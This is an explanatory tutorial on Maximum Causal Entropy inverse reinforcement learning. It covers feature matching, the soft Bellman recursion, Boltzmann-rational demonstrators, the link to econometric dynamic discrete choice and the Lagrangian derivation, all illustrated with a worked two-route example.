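# Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Learning a Reward Function from Recorded Demonstrations

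## What problem does MCEIRL solve, and what does it take as input?

Maximum Causal Entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCEIRL) infers what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. It takes a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, assumes that the demonstrator usually but not always chose well, and finds the reward function that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. A reward function gives a number to every action in every situation, with higher numbers for better actions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced the method in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists it and a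 2008 predecessor as the basis of many current methods.

MCEIRL solves the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. IRL instead infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. Usually many reward functions would explain it, so MCEIRL uses the maximum causal entropy rule to choose one model of the demonstrator. Among the models that fit the record, it chooses the one that leaves the demonstrator's choices most uncertain.

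### Why learn a reward instead of writing it down?

Reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Writing a reward function means putting a number on each of these, so that a program can work out how much speed is worth one more lane change. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down those numbers with any confidence. They reported that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Gleave and Toyer point out that even the simpler task of putting a peg in a hole, guided by camera images, takes a non-trivial reward function.

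Demonstrating a behaviour is often easier than specifying it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) starts from this observation and divides the field into two approaches. Behavioural cloning copies the behaviour directly by learning which action to take in each situation. IRL learns the objective behind the behaviour and then works out how to act on it.

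Copying a demonstrator's actions can work well without learning a reward. ALVINN, a small neural network from the late 1980s, learned to steer a vehicle from images, and Osa and colleagues count it among the field's first successes. Abbeel and Ng gave two arguments for learning a reward instead. The first, that replaying a driver's trajectory fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time, applies only to replaying a fixed path, which ALVINN did not do. The second and stronger argument is that reinforcement learning as a field rests on the idea that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. A program that has only copied actions has little to go on in a situation unlike any in the recordings, but a reward function still ranks the options there if it is the right one.

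Demonstrations can also be cheap. Gleave and Toyer mention car manufacturers, who can learn from the way their customers already drive.

### The decision problem

MCEIRL needs a precise description of the situation in which the demonstrator acted. The standard description is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) explains with the example of ships sailing to a port. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, in this case the ship's square on a grid. The *actions* are heading north, south, east or west. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. For example, a ship that heads north may move one square, move two, or stay where it is. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

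A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A ship that follows a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of the person or agent the method learns from.

In symbols, let s stand for a state, a for an action and s′ for the state that comes next. The dynamics are P(s′ | s, a). An episode lasts for T actions, at times t = 0, 1, …, T − 1, and T is the *horizon*. The policy is π_t(a | s), with a subscript because the best action may depend on how much time is left. To get the probability of a trajectory, start with the probability of its first state and multiply, at every step, by π_t(a | s) for the action and by P(s′ | s, a) for the state that followed. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward,

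Σ_t r(s_t, a_t), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1,

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Many authors, Abbeel and Ng among them, also multiply the reward at time t by γ^t, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With a finite horizon the total stays finite without this, and γ = 1 in what follows unless the text gives another value.

### Features and linear reward

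A few dozen voyages are not enough data to learn a separate reward for every square of a large map, so the standard form of MCEIRL assumes that the reward is built from *features*, measurable properties of a state and action that might matter to the demonstrator. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest features for whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes taxi routes through Pittsburgh using 22 counts, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

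Write φ(s, a) for the list of feature values and θ for a list of weights of the same length k. A *linear reward* is the weighted sum

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_kφ_k(s, a).

The features are known, and the method learns their weights. The reward must be linear in the features, but a feature can be any function, such as the square of the speed or a marker that equals 1 in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. With one marker for every state-action pair, any reward function can be written in this linear form, but the method then has to learn one weight per pair, and there are far too few demonstrations to determine them all. With a short list of features, the same demonstrations constrain each weight better, but the designer has decided in advance what the demonstrator could have cared about. If taxi drivers avoid a street because it is steep and no feature records steepness,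 the learned reward cannot include a dislike of hills.

### What goes in and what comes out

Heim lists three inputs besides the settings of the learning procedure: the MDP without its reward, the observed behaviours, and a feature vector for every state and action. Spelled out for a finite horizon, MCEIRL takes

- the demonstrations, as sequences of states and actions;
- the features φ(s, a);
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), together with the possible states and actions and the probabilities of the starting states;
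- the horizon T.

The dynamics are the hardest input to obtain. MCEIRL needs them because a choice reveals a preference only when compared with what the other choices would have led to. A road map supplies the dynamics for a taxi, but for many tasks in the physical world nobody has them in usable form. Gleave and Toyer describe later approximations that don't require them.

MCEIRL outputs the weights θ and a policy that imitates the demonstrator. The method needs the policy to find θ, because it can only evaluate a candidate θ by working out how a demonstrator with those weights would tend to act. For some purposes, only the policy matters. Ziebart and his co-authors wanted to answer questions such as how likely a driver is to take a given street. Someone who wants a machine to act well in a new place will care more about θ.

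### The problem before 2004

Osa and colleagues trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, in which an engineer asks what costs would make a given controller the best one. They credit the term to Stuart Russell in 1998. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

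Their condition is short enough to state. Take a finite set of states, a reward that depends on the state alone, and a discount factor γ. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a. Label the actions so that the observed policy picks action 1 everywhere. That policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state,

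where I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for someone who keeps to the policy. The condition then requires that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. Now put in a reward of zero everywhere. Both sides are zero and the condition holds, whatever the policy was. As Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, this empty reward is always a possible solution.

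Ng and Russell called the difficulty degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences among rewards. They looked for a reward that maximises the margin between the observed actions and the next-best ones, and they favoured rewards that are small and mostly zero. These heuristics are sensible, but nothing in the observed behaviour supports them. Their formulation also assumes that the behaviour is optimal, though people are seldom so consistent. If a driver leaves the same junction by one road on Monday and another on Tuesday, with the same destination and traffic, both choices are optimal only under a reward that ranks the two roads exactly equal.

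### Feature expectations and the matching guarantee

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the expert's reward and instead looked for a policy that does as well as the expert under that reward, without knowing what the reward is. For linear rewards, a line of algebra shows that this is possible.

The *feature expectations* of a policy are the average total of each feature over the course of an episode:

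μ(π) = E_π[Σ_t φ(s_t, a_t)].

Here E_π means the average over the trajectories that π produces. Suppose the demonstrator's true weights are θ*, which nobody else knows. The expected return of any policy π under those weights is

E_π[Σ_t θ*·φ(s_t, a_t)] = θ*·E_π[Σ_t φ(s_t, a_t)] = θ*·μ(π).

The weights are constants, so they move outside the average, and the expected return depends only on θ* and μ(π). Let μ_D be the demonstrator's feature expectations. If a policy has μ(π) = μ_D, then θ*·μ(π) = θ*·μ_D, so its expected return equals the demonstrator's for every θ*.

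Suppose a courier's trips and a program's trips both average 12 kilometres of main road and 3 left turns. If the courier's reward weights are −1 per kilometre and −2 per left turn, both average a reward of −18. If the courier dislikes left turns more, at −5 each, both average −27. The program does as well as the courier in either case, so matching the courier's average reward doesn't require knowing which weights are correct.

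Matching is also necessary if the weights θ* could be anything. If μ(π) and μ_D differ, then for θ* = μ(π) − μ_D the two returns differ by ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖², which is greater than zero.

Feature expectations cannot be expected to match exactly on real data, but an approximate match still limits the difference in returns. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the two lists of feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. They also bounded the number of demonstrations that suffice to estimate μ_D. For a fixed accuracy, discount factor and probability of failure, this number grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features. If the true reward has a part that the features miss, the extra loss is at most proportional to the size of that part.

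However, the guarantee is only that the program's average return will equal the demonstrator's in the environment where the demonstrator acted. A program that matches a mediocre driver is therefore also a mediocre driver. The guarantee also doesn't cover the weights, and Abbeel and Ng said that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

In each round, the algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. If the expert's feature expectations still lie between those of the policies found, choosing one of these policies at random at the start of each episode, with suitably weighted probabilities, gives averages close to the expert's.

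### From matching to maximum entropy

Tossing a coin to choose between a reckless policy and a timid one is an odd model of a careful driver, even when the averages agree. Many other policies and mixtures also satisfy feature matching, and Ziebart and his colleagues objected in 2008 that Abbeel and Ng had offered no way to choose among them. They turned to the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had put forward in 1957. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. The principle is to choose the most uncertain distribution that agrees with the evidence, since any other would build in a preference that the evidence does not support. Ziebart and his colleagues applied it to whole paths, and the resulting method, MaxEnt IRL, gives a single stochastic policy instead of a mixture.

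MaxEnt IRL suits problems where actions have predictable outcomes, such as choosing turns on a road network. When outcomes are uncertain, its exact form is generally intractable, and the 2008 paper used an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. The 2010 paper removed that assumption by maximising causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what was known when it was chosen, so later chance outcomes cannot influence earlier decisions. The resulting model is a demonstrator who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the use of causal entropy to very large populations of interacting agents.

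### The two-route example

A small decision problem can show most of what MCEIRL does. The example here simplifies Gleave and Toyer's RiskyPath, which they simplified from an example in Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The thesis covers the theory at length.

A traveller at a starting point can take a safe route or a shortcut. The safe route always reaches the goal, passing through an intermediate state with only one available action. The shortcut leads directly to either the goal or a hazard, each with probability 1/2. The two features are φ_g, which records that the traveller ended at the goal, and φ_h, which records that the traveller ended at the hazard. Their weights are θ_g and θ_h.

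| State | Action | What follows | φ_g | φ_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Safe route | Intermediate state, always | 0 | 0 |
| Start | Shortcut | Goal or hazard, probability 1/2 each | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | Continue | Goal, always | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | Finish | Journey over | 1 | 0 |
| Hazard | Finish | Journey over | 0 | 1 |
| Journey over | Wait | Journey over | 0 | 0 |

The horizon is T = 3. A traveller on the safe route uses all three actions: safe route, continue, finish. A traveller who takes the shortcut finishes one step sooner and waits during the last step, which earns no reward. No feature measures time, so the reward cannot represent a preference for speed. The only real decision is which route to take at the first step.

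Gleave and Toyer fixed the rewards in their version at 1 for the goal and −100 for the bad outcome, and asked what a model would do. Here the rewards θ_g and θ_h are unknown, but the behaviour has been recorded. Nine in ten demonstrators take the safe route and one in ten takes the shortcut. There are enough recordings for chance to even out, so half of those who take the shortcut reach the goal and half meet the hazard.

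## How does MCEIRL assume the demonstrator chooses?

In MCEIRL's exponential choice rule, the value of an action includes both the immediate reward and the rewards likely to follow. Researchers call someone who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same exponential form. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes such a demonstrator as acting almost at random when the actions lead to similar total rewards, and nearly always taking the best action when its total reward is much higher.

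### The soft Bellman recursion

The value of an action depends on what the demonstrator will do afterwards, and those later choices are random too. Three equations, the *soft Bellman recursion*, take care of this:

Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

The first line gives the value of taking action a in state s at time t, which is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. The average, written E, weights each possible next state by its probability under the dynamics P(s′ | s, a).

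The second line computes the *soft value* of the state itself by exponentiating the value of each available action, adding the results, and taking the natural logarithm of the sum. This operation is called log-sum-exp.

The third line turns values into probabilities by dividing exp Q_t(s, a) by exp V_t(s). Because exp V_t(s) is the sum of exp Q_t(s, a) over all actions, the probabilities add up to 1.

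The first line uses V from one step later, so the calculation starts at the end. Nothing follows the last action, so V_T is zero and Q_{T−1} is the immediate reward. The second line then gives V_{T−1}, the first line gives Q_{T−2}, and so on back to time 0. This *backward pass* handles each combination of time, state and action once. Gleave and Toyer note that calculating the same policy naively would require enumerating exponentially many trajectories.

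When a problem has no fixed horizon, only a state where the task ends, Heim repeats the update until the values stop changing. In the shipping example, the squares one move from the port get a value first, then the squares two moves away, and so on across the map.

Ordinary value iteration, the standard way to compute an optimal policy, runs the same backward pass with a different second line. It sets V_t(s) to the largest Q_t(s, a), and its policy then takes the best action every time. MCEIRL puts log-sum-exp in place of the maximum, which is why the values are called soft. For two actions worth x and y,

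log(eˣ + eʸ) = max(x, y) + log(1 + e^(−|x − y|)).

The soft value is therefore always a little above the maximum. The excess is log 2, about 0.69, when the two actions have equal values, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap between their values grows. The excess can be larger with more actions, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives an upper bound of the logarithm of the number of actions.

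The first line is the same in both methods. It takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes, because the demonstrator can choose actions but not their outcomes. This distinction between choice and chance comes from maximising causal entropy, which leads to all three equations.

### The recursion on the two-route example

Suppose the traveller's weights are θ = (1, −1), so that ending at the goal gives a reward of 1 and ending at the hazard gives a reward of −1. With a horizon of 3, the backward pass starts at time 2.

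| Time | State | Action | Q | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Goal | Finish | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Journey over | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Intermediate | Continue | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Goal | Finish | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Hazard | Finish | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | Start | Safe route | 1 | 1.313 |
| 0 | Start | Shortcut | 0 | 1.313 |

In every state but the first there is only one action, so log-sum-exp simply returns that action's value. At the start, the safe route leads to the intermediate state, which is worth 1. The shortcut leads to the goal or the hazard with equal probability, so it is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. The soft value of the start is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313, and the traveller takes the safe route with probability

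exp(1 − 1.313) = 0.731.

An optimal traveller with the same weights would take it every time. The recorded travellers took it nine times in ten, so the weights (1, −1) underestimate how careful they were.

The soft value of 1.313 is the sum of the traveller's expected reward, 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0 = 0.731, and the entropy of the choice between the two routes, 0.582. In general, the soft value of a state is the expected reward from that state on plus the expected entropy of the choices still to come.

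### Near-ties and costly mistakes

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another gives a simple rule:

log[π_t(a | s) / π_t(b | s)] = Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, b).

The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The safe route is worth θ_g and the shortcut ½(θ_g + θ_h), so the difference is ½(θ_g − θ_h).

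| θ_g | θ_h | Difference in value | Probability of the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 0.993 |

A traveller who hardly minds which way the journey ends picks a route almost at random. The second row shows that large rewards alone don't make the traveller choose carefully. Both endings are worth a lot, but the hazard is worth nearly as much as the goal, so the traveller gives up little reward by taking the shortcut.

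Gleave and Toyer's rewards of 1 and −100 are at the other extreme. They make the difference in value 50.5 and the probability of taking the shortcut about 1 in 10²². If even one recorded traveller took the shortcut, weights like these would fit the record extremely badly.

Even a small chance of error still adds up over a long episode. At a difference of 5, the traveller chooses correctly 99.3% of the time, but has about an even chance of making a hundred such decisions in a row without a mistake.

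### The rationality parameter

Two people can have the same preferences and differ in how reliably they act on them. A *rationality parameter* can represent this. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, write it as k and put it into the last two lines of the recursion:

V_t(s) = (1/k) log Σ_a exp(k Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a | s) = exp(k[Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)])

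The demonstrator comes closer to perfect optimality as k grows. As k falls towards zero, the rewards have less effect on its choices, and the traveller in the example comes closer to taking each route half the time. Many authors use the reciprocal of k, called the *temperature*, so k is the inverse temperature. The recursion as first stated has k = 1.

The standard model can leave k out because the record cannot separate it from the scale of the reward. To see why, multiply the equations for Q and V by k and define Q′ = kQ and V′ = kV. The result is

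Q′_t(s, a) = (kθ)·φ(s, a) + E[V′_{t+1}(s′)]

V′_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q′_t(s, a)

and the policy becomes exp(Q′ − V′). This is the original recursion with weights kθ. A traveller with weights (1, −1) and k = 2 takes the safe route with probability 0.881, and so does a traveller with weights (2, −2) and k = 1. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the usual practice is to set the temperature to 1 and read the rewards in the units that result.

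The size of the learned weights therefore depends on both how much the demonstrator cares and how consistently the demonstrator acts. If MCEIRL learns weights twice as large from one driver as from another, the first driver may have stronger preferences or may be more attentive. The ratios between one driver's weights don't have this problem, because k multiplies all of them equally.

Outside information can separate the two. For instance, if one part of the reward is a known sum of money, its learned weight is the number of units of value per dollar, which gives k for a reward measured in dollars.

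### Why not assume a perfectly optimal demonstrator?

A single action can refute a model in which the demonstrator chooses without randomness, although such a model would be simpler. If the weights make the safe route strictly better (θ_g > θ_h), an optimal traveller never takes the shortcut. The probability of a whole record is a product over its actions, so one shortcut among thousands of journeys makes it zero.

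Since the recorded travellers used both routes, only weights with θ_g = θ_h remain. The optimal model therefore implies that people who avoided the shortcut nine times in ten did not care whether they reached the goal or the hazard. It also cannot explain why they avoided it that often, because any split between tied actions is optimal.

Under the soft recursion, every available action has a probability above zero. Gleave and Toyer see this as important for modelling people, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks. If a few travellers take shortcuts, the estimate of how much the travellers fear the hazard falls, but the other travellers' records still count as evidence. However, no record of possible actions can rule out the model. We can recognise a poor model only by the low probability it gives the record or by its poor predictions of new behaviour.

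Economists ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. If mileage were all that mattered, the optimal rule would be to replace every engine above a threshold mileage and keep the rest. But Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. A separate threshold for each type of bus would not have explained his choices much better. In a group of 37 buses bought in 1975, all with the same engine model, replacements ranged from 121,300 to 387,300 miles.

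### Mistakes, or influences the observer cannot see?

When a demonstrator who usually takes the safe route takes another route, they may have made a mistake or had a reason that the features leave out.

Gleave and Toyer take the first view. They describe the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions, the causal entropy, and say that this lets the method treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Taken literally, the bonus is a strange motive, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see no clear economic reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They do mention one possible basis, a 2015 result by Matejka and McKay. If someone has to give up some reward to learn about the options, and entropy measures how much, they choose by a formula of the same exponential kind. That result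 covers a single decision, and applying it to a sequence of decisions would also require a model of how the person's beliefs change. People also make systematic errors, which a bonus for randomising does not describe.

Rust took the second view. In Rust's model, Zurcher always chooses optimally, but uses information that the statistician lacks. For example, Zurcher might know that an engine is knocking, which the odometer does not record. When data did not fit an optimal rule, researchers usually added an error term to the rule's predictions. Rust objected that this was inconsistent, because it assumes both that a person optimises and that the person randomly departs from the optimum.

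Rust's approach belongs to a branch of econometrics called *dynamic discrete choice*, which infers people's preferences from their choices over time. Each action a has an ordinary reward plus an extra amount ε(a) called a *shock*. The demonstrator sees all the shocks before choosing and takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The observer sees only the state and the action, so the choice looks random.

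How random it looks depends on the distribution of the shocks. The convenient choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With its centre placed so that the average shock is zero, the probability that a shock falls below x is

exp(−e^(−x−c)), where c ≈ 0.577.

Shocks to different actions are independent, so the probability that every Q(s, a) + ε(a) falls below x is the product of one such term for each action. The exponents add up, and the product is

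exp(−e^(−x−c) Σ_a exp Q(s, a)) = exp(−e^(−(x−V)−c)), with V = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

This is the original Gumbel distribution shifted by V, so the best available option, including its shock, is worth V on average. V is the soft value. A similar calculation shows that action a is the best option with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V).

So the econometric model leads to the same recursion. Osa and colleagues called the connection intriguing because the economists had reached the recursion by a completely different analysis. Rawat and Rust describe the two models as nearly isomorphic. Kang proves that, when their scales match, the same reward produces the same policy and the same distribution of recorded trajectories in both models. We therefore can't tell from any number of demonstrations whether the demonstrators were careless or well informed.

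The match depends on two assumptions about the shocks. First, given the state, each period's shocks must be independent of earlier ones. Rust admitted that this was a strong assumption. For example, an engine that knocks in March will probably knock in April. Second, the shocks must follow the Gumbel distribution. Rawat and Rust say that its main advantage is computational, because alternatives such as the normal distribution give no comparable formulas.

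The soft value is easier to justify with shocks than with mistakes. Suppose the traveller can leave the goal through either of two identical doors, each worth 1. The soft value of the goal rises from 1 to 1 + log 2 = 1.693. At the start, the safe route is now worth 1.693 and the shortcut 0.347, so the probability of the safe route rises from 0.731 to 0.794. Shocks justify this increase because the traveller can pick whichever door is better that day, but if the randomness is only error, a second identical door should not raise the goal's value.

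Bayesian IRL, a 2007 method that infers a probability distribution over reward functions, avoids this effect. It uses the exponential choice rule but computes the values with an ordinary maximum. Rawat and Rust interpret this as treating random choices as errors in optimisation. Under Bayesian IRL, the probability of choosing the safe route stays at 0.731 however many doors there are.

The explanation also affects what a machine should do with the learned reward. In the original example, with weights (1, −1), a machine that always chooses the safe route earns 1. If the travellers took the shortcut by mistake, they earned 0.731 on average, less than the machine. If they took it when they could see that it suited them, they earned 1.313 on average, counting the shocks, which is more than the machine.

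## Why maximise causal entropy, and not ordinary entropy?

Assuming either random mistakes or hidden shocks leads to the soft Bellman recursion. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues derived it without assuming any reason why people behave unpredictably. They asked what policy an observer should attribute to a demonstrator if the observer knows only the dynamics and the demonstrator's feature expectations. The answer depends on how the observer measures uncertainty, and ordinary entropy is the wrong measure when actions have uncertain outcomes.

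### The maximum entropy principle

The entropy of a probability distribution p over outcomes x is

H(p) = −Σ_x p(x) log p(x).

It is zero when one outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes it is greatest, at log n, when all of them are equally likely. If the known facts are the averages of some quantities f(x), the distribution that Jaynes's principle selects has the form

p(x) ∝ exp(λ·f(x)),

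where the numbers λ take whatever values make the averages come out right.

In MaxEnt IRL, each x is a whole trajectory, f(x) is the list of its feature totals, and λ becomes the reward weights θ, so a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. But a trajectory records both the demonstrator's actions and their random outcomes. The probabilities of those outcomes are already known, because the dynamics are an input to the method, so the only unknown is how the demonstrator chooses actions.

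### Splitting the entropy of a trajectory

The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum with separate terms for choice and chance:

log p(τ) = log P(s₀) + Σ_t log π_t(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Reversing the sign and averaging over trajectories gives the split that Gleave and Toyer derive from the chain rule for entropy:

H(τ) = H(S₀) + Σ_t H(A_t | S_t) + Σ_t H(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).

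Here H(A_t | S_t) is the average uncertainty about the action once the state is known. The sum of these terms is the *causal entropy*, written H(A‖S). The last sum is the *state-transition entropy*, the uncertainty about what the environment will do. The entropy of the starting state, H(S₀), does not depend on the policy.

In the two-route example, let p be the probability of the safe route. The causal entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The state-transition entropy is (1 − p) log 2, because only the shortcut involves a coin toss. Suppose an observer has no recordings. Maximising causal entropy gives p = 1/2, an even split between the routes. Maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory gives p = 1/3, because the highest-entropy distribution makes the three possible trajectories equally likely, and two of them begin with the shortcut. The observer would conclude that travellers take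 the shortcut twice as often as the safe route, only because the shortcut can end in two ways.

This problem also occurs outside IRL. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Janzing, 2021) describes the same paradox for causes and effects in general, where ordinary maximum entropy raises the probability of causes that have more possible effects.

Another alternative, the entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones, fails in the opposite direction. In the two-route example, the state after the first step always shows which route the traveller took, so this conditional entropy is zero for every p and cannot rank one policy above another. Causal entropy is never smaller than this conditional entropy, because it does not condition on later states, which can carry information about earlier actions. Information theorists had already developed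 the idea behind causal entropy for communication channels with feedback, where a sender's next signal can depend on feedback already received but not on later feedback. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, a journal version of the work, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) describe the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In MCEIRL, the unknown process is the policy and the known one is the dynamics.

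### The optimisation problem

MCEIRL looks for the policy π that maximises

H(A‖S) = E_π[−Σ_t log π_t(a_t | s_t)]

subject to two requirements:

- its feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, E_π[Σ_t φ(s_t, a_t)] = μ_D;
- its action probabilities add up to 1 in every state at every time.

Of the recorded travellers, 95% ended at the goal and 5% at the hazard. A policy that takes the safe route with probability p reaches the goal with probability (1 + p)/2. Matching the recorded 95% therefore requires p = 0.9, and maximising entropy cannot change this value.

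Matching the feature averages usually doesn't determine a single policy. If the goal again has two identical doors that no feature distinguishes, sending everyone through the left door matches the averages, and so does any other split. The maximum causal entropy policy sends half the travellers through each door, because nothing in the record favours either.

Some recent work uses causal entropy only to break ties like this one. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) introduces it to choose among policies with the right feature expectations while adding as little bias as possible. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal for some unknown linear reward. Any policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations then earns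 the same reward and is optimal too, so they choose the one with the highest causal entropy. The entropy in their setup represents only the observer's uncertainty, not a preference for randomness in the demonstrator.

### From the Lagrangian to the soft Bellman recursion

The standard way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective, with a multiplier for each quantity that has to match. Gleave and Toyer carry this out in full. Their *Lagrangian* is

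Λ(π, θ) = H(A‖S) + θ·(E_π[Σ_t φ(s_t, a_t)] − μ_D).

So far θ is just a list of penalties for missing the targets. For a fixed θ, the term θ·μ_D is constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises

E_π[Σ_t (θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − log π_t(a_t | s_t))].

The action probabilities must still add up to 1, which takes a further multiplier λ_t(s) for each state and time. Next, differentiate with respect to a single probability π_t(a | s). Changing it matters only if the demonstrator reaches state s at time t, so the derivative contains the probability of getting there, ρ_t(s). At the maximum the derivative is zero:

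ρ_t(s)[θ·φ(s, a) + F_t(s, a) − log π_t(a | s) − 1] + λ_t(s) = 0.

F_t(s, a) stands for everything that follows: the expected total of θ·φ − log π over all later steps, after taking action a in state s. Dividing by ρ_t(s) and rearranging gives

log π_t(a | s) = [θ·φ(s, a) + F_t(s, a)] − [1 − λ_t(s)/ρ_t(s)].

Only the left-hand bracket depends on the action. Call it Q_t(s, a), and call the other bracket V_t(s). Then

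π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)),

which is the exponential choice rule. Because the probabilities add up to 1, V_t(s) must be log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a), the soft value.

It remains to work out F. Suppose the next state is s′ and the next action a′. The next step contributes θ·φ(s′, a′) − log π_{t+1}(a′ | s′), and the steps after it contribute F_{t+1}(s′, a′). Together these come to

Q_{t+1}(s′, a′) − log π_{t+1}(a′ | s′) = V_{t+1}(s′),

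whichever action a′ was. So F_t(s, a) is the average of V_{t+1}(s′) over the possible next states, and Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]. This completes the soft Bellman recursion. The average over next states is an ordinary one because causal entropy contains no log P terms.

A zero derivative could also mark a minimum or a saddle point. To rule this out, work backwards from the last step. With the later steps settled, a policy's contribution in one state is

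Σ_a π(a)[Q(a) − log π(a)] = V − KL(π ‖ exp(Q − V)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the exponential rule is the unique best choice in every state the demonstrator can reach.

### Why the multipliers are reward weights

In the final recursion, θ·φ(s, a) takes the place of the reward in the ordinary Bellman equation. Gleave and Toyer conclude that we are "(somewhat)" justified in treating θ as the weights of a reward function. Their caution is reasonable, because we never assumed in the derivation that the demonstrator had a reward.

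Each multiplier gives the rate at which the causal entropy falls as the corresponding target rises. If the share of travellers on the safe route rose from 90% to 91%, the causal entropy would fall from 0.325 to 0.303. Calculating the fall from the multipliers gives almost the same result, 0.01 × ½(θ_g − θ_h) = 0.022, because the multipliers that reproduce the 90% share satisfy ½(θ_g − θ_h) = log 9. If the travellers had split evenly between the routes, the constraint would not have reduced the entropy, and the two multipliers would have been equal.

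The weights therefore measure how far the policy must depart from choosing actions uniformly at random to match the recorded averages. Interpreting them as what the travellers wanted requires assuming that travellers actually choose by the exponential rule, whether because of mistakes or shocks.

### Is the problem convex?

In a convex problem, any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best overall. Ziebart and colleagues prove their result by treating the maximum causal entropy problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it is not convex in general. Both are correct because they refer to different variables.

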